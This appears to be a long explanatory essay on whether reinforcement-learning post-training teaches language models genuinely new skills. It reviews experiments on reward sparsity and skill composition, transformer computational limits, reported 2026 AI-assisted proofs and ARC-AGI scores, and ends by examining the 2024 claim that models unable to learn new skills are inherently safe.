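Suppose the only correct response is a particular sequence of 20 symbols, each with ten possibilities. A model that guesses has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of earning a reward, and a failed attempt doesn't show which symbols were right. If a program instead checks each symbol as the model writes it, the model needs at most ten tries per symbol, or 200 in total.

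Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that if the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of rewards that training needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does little better than chance, training on final answers may need a number of rewards that grows exponentially with the length of the response. In the worst case, no other training method that uses only final-answer rewards can avoid this exponential growth. With a reward for each step, the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to the length.

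The proof applies to a simplified model in which each prompt has one correct response and only the network's last layer learns, so the features stay fixed, as in lazy training. The theorem shows that a base model can be a barrier, but not that a network that builds new features will always face it.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training models to produce a line from the film *Forrest Gump*. Before this training, one small model produced the line about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only exact matches raised this to 10% at most. A reward that increased as the text got closer to the line raised it to nearly 50%.

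In the same experiment with the AIME problem about pairs of numbers, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 3.9% before training to 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer. It reached 92.2% when another language model gave partial credit for intermediate steps.

Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. But a model that succeeds on 3.9% of attempts has a pass@128 of over 99%, and one that succeeds on 0.5% will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, so both gains are amplification by the pass@k test. Each experiment also trained the model towards a single target, so neither shows that the model gained a skill it could use on other problems. When the researchers first trained the AIME model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate fell to zero and stayed there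 with both kinds of reward, although partial credit did teach it some of the intermediate steps again.

*RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provides a stronger test. The researchers invented a programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that result covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

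Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected, so the researchers first gave the model partial credit for each test case its program passed. Its partial-credit score soon levelled off, and it still wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the test puzzles, which it had not practised on.

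This is good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing solutions more frequent. But the model needed some way to earn its first rewards. Practice on a related family of puzzles, which also involved matching patterns, worked in place of partial credit, but practice on an equally difficult family about numbers did not. On a harder family, the model's partial credit rose a little and then stopped rising, and it never wrote a fully correct program.

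The prompt explained every instruction in the new language, and the programs use only those instructions. The model therefore did not have to invent any of its own, and it probably learned to combine the ones it had.

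## Whether models can learn combinations they were never shown

Researchers can't show that a combination of skills is new to a model unless they know what its training data contained, and nobody knows this for ordinary training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test, and let them continue. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so its pretraining data almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 problems.

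Many experiments on reinforcement learning use Qwen models and public tests, so a solution that looks like a new combination may be partly memorized. Even random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Some researchers therefore invent tasks that no model can have seen before, and themselves teach the model the individual skills it must combine.

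### Twenty-five functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them names, such as "func_16", that don't hint at what they do. One function removes repeated neighbours, so "hello" becomes "helo". Another doubles every letter. Removing repeats and then doubling turns "hello" into "hheelloo", while the opposite order gives "helo".

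The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model saw a function's definition and wrote worked answers. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions and trained the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model never saw the definitions again, so it had to learn what each function's name meant.

The researchers then split the functions into one group for practice and one for testing. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model scored about 90% on single functions, but below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had practised neither.

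Next-token training on the same pairs did not have this effect. The method used for this comparison, rejection fine-tuning, has the model attempt the problems and then trains it to predict the correct attempts token by token. The model gained less than one percentage point on three nested functions.

The results also differ from the pass@k pattern that Yue and colleagues found, in which the base model catches up when it gets enough attempts. On problems with five nested functions, the model that had practised pairs led the earlier model by about 4 points with one attempt and about 25 with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more attempts, because the earlier model could already solve many of those problems. This meant the model had some success with pairs from the start and could earn its first rewards, but it learned to solve longer combinations without having practised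 them.

Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the answers to problems with three functions. Before the model being tested practiced on pairs, more than half of its failures ignored the nesting, for instance by applying only one function, and over a third misread its structure. After practice, it never ignored the nesting, and its main mistake was getting a single function wrong. It solved 28.1% of the problems, whereas a model that always followed the nesting and got each function right 90% of the time would solve 0.9³, or 73%. Part of this gap may come from functions that make the string longer and the next step harder.

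The benefit carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills but had no reinforcement learning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised the pairs without learning the Countdown basics failed completely. Knowledge of string functions can't help with arithmetic, so the model probably learned something more general, such as working through the parts of a problem in order and keeping track of the results.

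### Practice on parts alone

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar difference between practising parts and practising combinations. Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways for a program to store information. A single operation might insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] to give [1, 2, 4, 3], while a longer task requires several insertions and deletions, each applied to the previous result. Reinforcement learning on single operations often improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly maintained or improved it on single operations. The researchers saw this in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

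This is partly because errors accumulate. He and colleagues add that a sequence can lead to intermediate states unlike any in the model's practice on single operations. The difference was largest in tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. After practising single operations, models did them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on larger tasks of this kind stayed close to zero.

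In the OMEGA tests, Sun and colleagues found that models could learn two mathematical methods separately, often with over 69% accuracy, and still fail when a problem required both. On problems that needed a change of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training on methods separately fails because it never rewards combining them.

Models still need to learn the parts. In one experiment, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic operations from reinforcement learning, along with every combination that used them. Accuracy fell for combinations of every length tested. Restoring only the individual operations did not teach the model to recombine them, but restoring combinations helped it with longer combinations.

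### A model with a known history

Yuan and colleagues' functions were new to Llama, but the model may already have learned to nest functions during pretraining, because its data included computer code, where nesting is common. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid the problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves.

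The task uses an artificial grammar with 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more short strings. Suppose that c can expand into ae, and a into bc. Then bae contracts to bc, and bc contracts to a. Pretraining used only chains of these single steps, with expansions and contractions mixed at random. In reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to a single symbol. It earned a reward if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended with the right symbol, whether or not the steps obeyed the grammar.

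The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one contraction at a time. Solving them requires shortcuts, such as going from bae to a in one step or making two separate contractions at once. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems this hard within 16 attempts.

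Because the researchers knew the whole grammar, they could check every step. The first successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Valid shortcuts that merge several contractions in a row began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single contractions by about 12,500. By the end, most of these shortcuts were ones the model had already used earlier in training. This is chunking, like giving the name H to three Gs in a row, except that nobody built a naming mechanism into the model.

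Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that a successful solution can contain an invalid step, which rejection fine-tuning copies along with the rest. Reinforcement learning with GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that are more common in the failures become rarer. This difference may also explain why next-token training did so little in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

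The shortcuts appeared earlier and more often when contractions tended to follow one another in the pretraining data. In a control experiment, the researchers made such runs less common but kept the overall share of contractions about the same. The model then developed far fewer shortcuts, so seeing contractions often was not enough if it rarely saw them in succession.

The token limit makes it harder to say what the model gained, because with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one contraction at a time. But even on the 16 easiest problems, whose ordinary solutions fit within the limit, it solved only 10 with 1,024 attempts at each.

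Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They replaced the logical operations with meaningless symbols and showed the model only steps that remove one operation at a time. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve with such steps, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. Before this training, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts.

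One of the shortcuts replaces "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X, since the part in brackets can never be true. The researchers never demonstrated this shortcut or set training problems that required it, but Qwen3 applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits. Qwen3's pretraining data probably included the same logic. The model may have drawn on that, though the unfamiliar symbols make this less likely.

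### Combinations of different shapes

A combination can be new because it nests more functions or because its parts fit together in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish these two kinds of novelty in Countdown by treating each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the root and the calculations that feed into it as branches.

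Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the models then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. To test whether models could learn new patterns, the researchers removed every training puzzle based on A/B + C, including its extensions to four numbers. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four.

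The base model could already write expressions in these forms, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that required them, even with 512 times the budget used in training. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught it when to use these forms. Park and colleagues decline to say whether this introduces a new kind of reasoning or brings back an old one.

Some arrangements of operations remained hard. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3). A model that writes from left to right must commit to dividing 8 before it writes the calculation showing that the divisor is 1/3. When a four-number solution ended in a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time if each side of the division used two numbers, 77% if the longer calculation came first, and 61% if it came second. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. All these solutions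 use the same four arithmetic operations, so knowing which operations a model can do isn't enough to predict which arrangements will be hard for it.

### Predicting what training can add

Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu distinguishes three situations that call for different training, based on whether the model can already produce complete solutions (support) and whether it can already perform the single steps (primitive coverage).

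If coverage and support are both high, the model is in the amplification regime, and reinforcement learning should make its successes more reliable. If coverage is high but support is low, the model is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning can then work only if the model sometimes produces a complete solution by chance. Otherwise, the model needs help such as worked combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps. If both are low, the model is acquisition-limited, and developers should first teach it the missing steps.

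Qu also proposes a way to check whether combining the steps is really the obstacle. Researchers give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measure H(t), the probability that it completes the rest. The composition gap is

H(t) − H(0),

where H(0) is the model's success without help. A model that never solves a problem alone, but finishes it 80% of the time after seeing the first step, has a gap of 80 percentage points.

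Qu tested the framework on three small models, using two operations, F (rotate the string) and G (add three to the first digit). Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Some versions of each model learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Some then studied 100 or 300 worked combinations. Finally, every version went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" figures are averages over three runs.

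| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

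The models that had learned only F stayed at zero, as the framework predicts. The models that had learned F and G separately did each operation almost perfectly on request, but before reinforcement learning none of them solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning made no difference to two of these models but raised Gemma from zero to 47.6%.

Qu went back to Gemma's training logs to find out why. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and at that rate 9,600 attempts on the test problems would more likely than not all fail. A test can therefore show zero support even when the model succeeds just often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Qu proposed this explanation after seeing the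 result, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

It also helps reconcile these results with those of Yuan and colleagues. Their model could already solve some pairs of functions, so it received rewards when trained on them. Two of Qu's models were as good at both operations as Gemma, but apparently never combined them correctly, so training had nothing to reinforce.

The models that learned F and then studied 300 combinations are more puzzling. When Qu asked them to do G alone, they were right at most 1% of the time, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions. They had learned G only under particular conditions and could not use it freely wherever it was needed. Their measured primitive coverage was close to zero, so the measure did not capture an operation they could use.

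Qu accepts that the experiments don't show coverage predicting anything beyond what support already predicts. Reinforcement learning improved every model with at least one recorded success, and no others. But knowing both operations made the worked combinations much more useful. After 100 worked combinations, all three models that had already learned G solved some test problems, while the models that hadn't learned it solved none.

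All of Qu's models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the tasks are artificial, with two simple operations and a program that can check every step. A real mathematical problem may have several good solutions that divide into steps in different ways, and coverage depends on which division the researchers choose. Qu also has no principled way to decide how much support or coverage counts as high. The other experiments in this section used models with at most 8 billion parameters, except that Park and colleagues briefly examined a larger theorem prover. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations, but not how often it does so in the largest models.

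### Is a learned combination a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues answer yes. They define a new skill as a way of reasoning that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model previously could not. They note that psychologists describe human learning in similar terms. For example, someone who can steer, brake and change gear separately still has to learn to drive. On this view, Gemma gained a skill when it learned to combine F and G.

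The opposite answer is that the model only rearranged what it had. Every sequence of Fs and Gs could already be built from Gemma's primitives, and every valid shortcut in the artificial grammar follows from the grammar's rules. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report an experiment that supports this view. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forward from the start, backward from the end, or either way. The two methods suit different problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems brought the model that knew both methods to at least 95% accuracy, mainly because it learned which one to use. The models that knew only one method stalled at about 50% or 60%, and neither came up with the other method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning refines patterns from earlier training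 but does not create entirely new ones.

A learned combination is a new skill but not a new primitive. Having both primitives is not enough to guarantee the skill, since two of Qu's models had both and still could not combine them after 150 updates of reinforcement learning. But these experiments don't show that reinforcement learning alone can supply a missing primitive. The models that started with only F gained some use of G by studying 300 worked combinations before reinforcement learning began.

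## What a fixed stock of parts does and does not limit

A learner that can only do F will never turn 12345 into 53451, however much time it has. This is a limit in principle, but a learner can also be limited in practice. For example, DreamCoder's starting operations could express a program that sorts lists, but a brute-force search for it would have taken more than 10⁷² years. Arguments that learners gain nothing new usually concern limits in principle, while anyone who relies on a system needs to know its limits in practice.

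### Problems that no program can solve

Some limits remain however rich the primitives are. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, it could be used to build another program, D. D reads the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H's output is yes, D loops forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H's output is wrong in this case, so a program that is always correct cannot exist.

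If the Church-Turing thesis is correct, no new primitive that a computer could use would remove this limit. But the limit rules out only a method that can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and Turing's proof does not show which programs they will fail on.

Kurt Gödel had already found a related limit on proof. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes this limit as showing that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything".

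### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers have a further limit, which depends on how people run them. A language model writes one token at a time, passing the text so far through its layers once for each token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. These circuits consist of simple gates, such as one that outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, up to a fixed power of that length, but the number of layers stays the same. Such a circuit can therefore do many operations at once but only a fixed number in succession.

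The proof assumes that the transformer stores numbers with limited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical. Transformers do most of their work in parallel, which makes it possible to train them on a huge scale. Merrill and Sabharwal think this parallelism also causes the limit, so other designs that are equally parallel will probably have similar limits.

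Long sequences of F and G are easy for such a circuit because the number of Fs before each G determines which digit that G changes, and a transformer can do all the counts at once. In the sequence F, F, G, F, G, the first G comes after two rotations, so it adds three to the original third digit. The second comes after three rotations, so it adds three to the original fourth digit. The two additions turn 12345 into 12675, and the three rotations turn that into 75126.

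Counting no longer works if we add a third operation, S, which swaps the first two digits, because where a digit ends up then depends on the exact order of all the swaps and rotations. When Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, complexity theorists widely believed, but had not proved, that no TC⁰ circuit can handle arbitrarily long sequences of these operations. If that is right, every transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on some sequences once they are long enough, although a large enough transformer could handle any particular length.

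### Why a scratchpad raises the ceiling

The model can get around this limit by writing down the string after each operation. It then only has to read the latest string and apply one more operation. In a model with 60 layers, an immediate answer can depend on at most 60 layers of computation in a row, but an answer given after writing 1,000 tokens can depend on up to about 60,000.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much writing out steps helps a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including long sequences of F, G and S. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems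 an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power. With no limit on writing, the model could imitate any Turing machine step by step.

The weights are the same in all these cases, so what a model can compute depends partly on how much it may write before answering. These theorems show only that some setting of the weights would work, not that training will find it.

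### Every provable theorem was there from the start

Formal proof shows how much the two kinds of limit can differ. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, dates from 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and Lean's kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules and axioms. One rule, for example, allows the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Every theorem that has a proof in Lean has therefore been in the closure of these rules and axioms since Lean's developers chose them.

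In principle, a short program could find a proof by running the kernel on every possible text, in order of length, until one proves the theorem. But the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Even if each line were a choice between just two options, there would be about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ candidate proofs of 76,000 lines.

Rule and Piantadosi's measure of possession can miss this difficulty if we measure information as Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on a program's length but not on how long it runs. The short search program and the statement of a provable theorem together specify a complete proof. By this measure, anyone who can state the theorem and run Lean already possesses practically all of its proof, even if the search would take billions of years. A useful measure of what a learner still needs must also limit the learner's time.

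For a system as rich as Lean, there is also no general way to tell from a complete list of the parts what the closure contains. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does. So if we could always tell whether a statement is provable in Lean, we could also tell whether any given program stops, assuming that Lean has no proofs of false statements. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program.

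### What AI systems proved in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

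Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Like the long proof, the short one could always have been built from the same fixed parts, but the team reached it by rewriting the long one.

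*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was itself new. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on a property called multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested the chain's length. Much of this is composition, on a scale that no mathematician had tried. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, the chain would have 1,000 links.

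On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also called the construction recursive.

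This proof has a Lean version too, which means the construction that Moshkovitz found so alien is a combination of Lean's rules and axioms. A piece of mathematics can be built from familiar rules and still be an idea that no expert in the field had thought of.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in early December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. AI has done more than find counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying many cases. The Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture are both true, so no counterexample could have settled them.

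Few people foresaw this. Mowshowitz reports that in July, forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge's announcement they predicted one in 2035, though many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave a proof a 0.05% chance. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that the company began training on 28 August. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians. They had access to Lean's rules and worked at the company that built the model, but they did not foresee what it would prove within a month.

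In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) compares the search to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. Persiflage wrote that Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, then agreed with a critic that this wording suggests a lack of agency. The critic had a good point, because picking out a particular book from such a library takes as much information as writing it.

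### Human guidance and cheap checking

Sceptics have two good reasons not to generalise from these results. The first is that people helped. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. OpenAI's results depended much less on human help. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The second reason is that this average leaves out the problems that the model attempted and failed to solve. The computation per success would be higher if they were included.

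The other reason is that mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Rubinstein's strictest check of the 76,000-line proof took five hours of computer time and no human judgement. Lean can also check a proof step by step, which avoids much of the difficulty that sparse rewards cause in reinforcement learning. By contrast, doctors who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks may have to wait years.

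In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus expects recent models to do best where a computer can verify the answers, and worse on open-ended real-world tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, largely agrees about where the methods behind these models will work, but finds this alarming. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI.

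The proofs fit the idea that systems improve at what people can test, since Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, also with AI help. Its central inequality still rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove. But mathematicians' first proofs can also be long and obscure, and the much shorter version of the Riemann proof took only five days.

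Even in mathematics, models are better at some tasks than others. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive, although it can often do in minutes what would take him hours. He says the work includes thinking of theorems, proving them and explaining them clearly, and that AI is still bad at some parts of it.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

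The AI researcher François Chollet questions whether a list of achievements can measure intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Without the technical details, his formula for each task is roughly

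(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two learners with the same prior knowledge become equally good at G, one after three examples and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent. If a programmer built G directly into a machine, the machine would have the skill without any intelligence, because it would not have had to generalise from anything.

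By this measure, a learner with a fixed stock of primitives can be highly intelligent if it needs little evidence to find the right combination of them. The proofs of 2026 do not show how efficient language models are, because the models had trained on an enormous amount of text before they attempted the problems.

Chollet designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure this efficiency with puzzles that are new to the test-taker. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles, each with a few examples of a hidden rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the system into small interactive worlds without stating the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results of this year's contest, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, compares two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

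| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2026 (Fields Model) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner, 2026 (Tufa Labs) | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with ARC Prize's software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's software | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra with its provider's adapter | 100% |

The winning contest entries can run offline, unlike OpenAI's models, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Both GPT-6 Astra scores come from the same model, and the 37-point difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. As with the scratchpad, how people run a model affects what it can do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, even the organization's standard harness lets a model carry forward its own notes. In one world,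 Astra used such notes to name the parts of a mechanism and record which controls moved them, much as a person might name combinations to save memory.

These scores make it hard to argue that language models only hold skills and cannot acquire them quickly. However, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of each task (GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% cost $26,000 in all) but leaves out the experience a model gained in training, which is part of Chollet's formula. A perfect score also does not guarantee reliability elsewhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that users complained about its failures.

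### Search, feedback and data

For a system with rich enough primitives, the practical limits come mainly from how much computation the search takes, the quality of feedback and the available data. The evidence is strongest for search, where there is now a proved example. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, you take every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiply the chosen numbers together, and add up the products. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* + *bc*. Addition and multiplication are enough to express it, but for a table with 50 rows, the sum has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ products, and even the best known methods need around 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, operations. The determinant differs only in giving half of the products a minus sign, yet it takes about 42,000 multiplications for a table of the same size.

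Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that this difference is unavoidable. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. These primitives are sufficient to compute it, but large tables require too many operations to be practical.

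It is less certain that finding proofs must take a lot of computation. If P equals NP, a program could find any proof in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the proof's length. Most complexity theorists think P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, many proofs may be easy to find with good guidance, and OpenAI's three-hour average is some evidence of this.

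The evidence that feedback matters is good but less direct. In controlled experiments, small models learned from partial credit when they could not learn from final answers alone, and the largest models have done very well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But these fields also have a great deal of training text, and developers put much of their effort into them, so the models' success there does not show how much feedback contributed.

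Questions outside mathematics often require data about the world. A system with enough time could prove a theorem without such data, because the theorem follows from its axioms. But someone has to measure whether a new drug damages the liver, since that does not follow from any axioms. How much data a system needs is uncertain. In ARC-AGI-3, a system gathers its own data by trying things out, and it needs fewer experiments if it chooses them well.

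All three limits can change while the primitives stay the same. Lean's three axioms were the same in November as in July, when forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s.

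## Whether "no new skills" makes a language model safe

In August 2024, the University of Bath announced research by its own scientists and the Technical University of Darmstadt, and said that language models have "no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction". From this, it concluded that they are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and pose no existential threat to humanity (University of Bath, 2024).

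The Bath and Darmstadt researchers had studied tasks that models can do without being trained on them, such as answering questions about social situations. Earlier research had treated these successes as new abilities that emerge when models get bigger. After running thousands of experiments, the team attributed the successes to in-context learning, memory and skill with language. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said the results were a reason not to fear that bigger models might acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning. The university expected bigger models to write better and follow detailed prompts better, but said they were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

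The announcement made an exception for misuse, and Tayyar Madabushi mentioned fake news and fraud, although he thought it premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, cautioned that the results did not mean AI posed no threat. In her view, they showed that people can control how the models learn, and that there was no evidence for the complex thinking skills associated with some of the feared threats.

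Tayyar Madabushi has since narrowed his position. The account of context-directed extrapolation that he and his co-authors published in 2026 leaves out agents and models that use tools. But the 2024 argument would be very useful if it worked, because it would show that a model is safe without anyone foreseeing each danger.

### From "no new skills" to "safe"

The university did not set out its reasoning step by step, but it seems to go roughly like this:

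1. The model lacks the skills it would need to do great harm.
2. It gains no new skills without explicit instruction.
3. Nobody will give it that instruction.
4. So the model stays safe.

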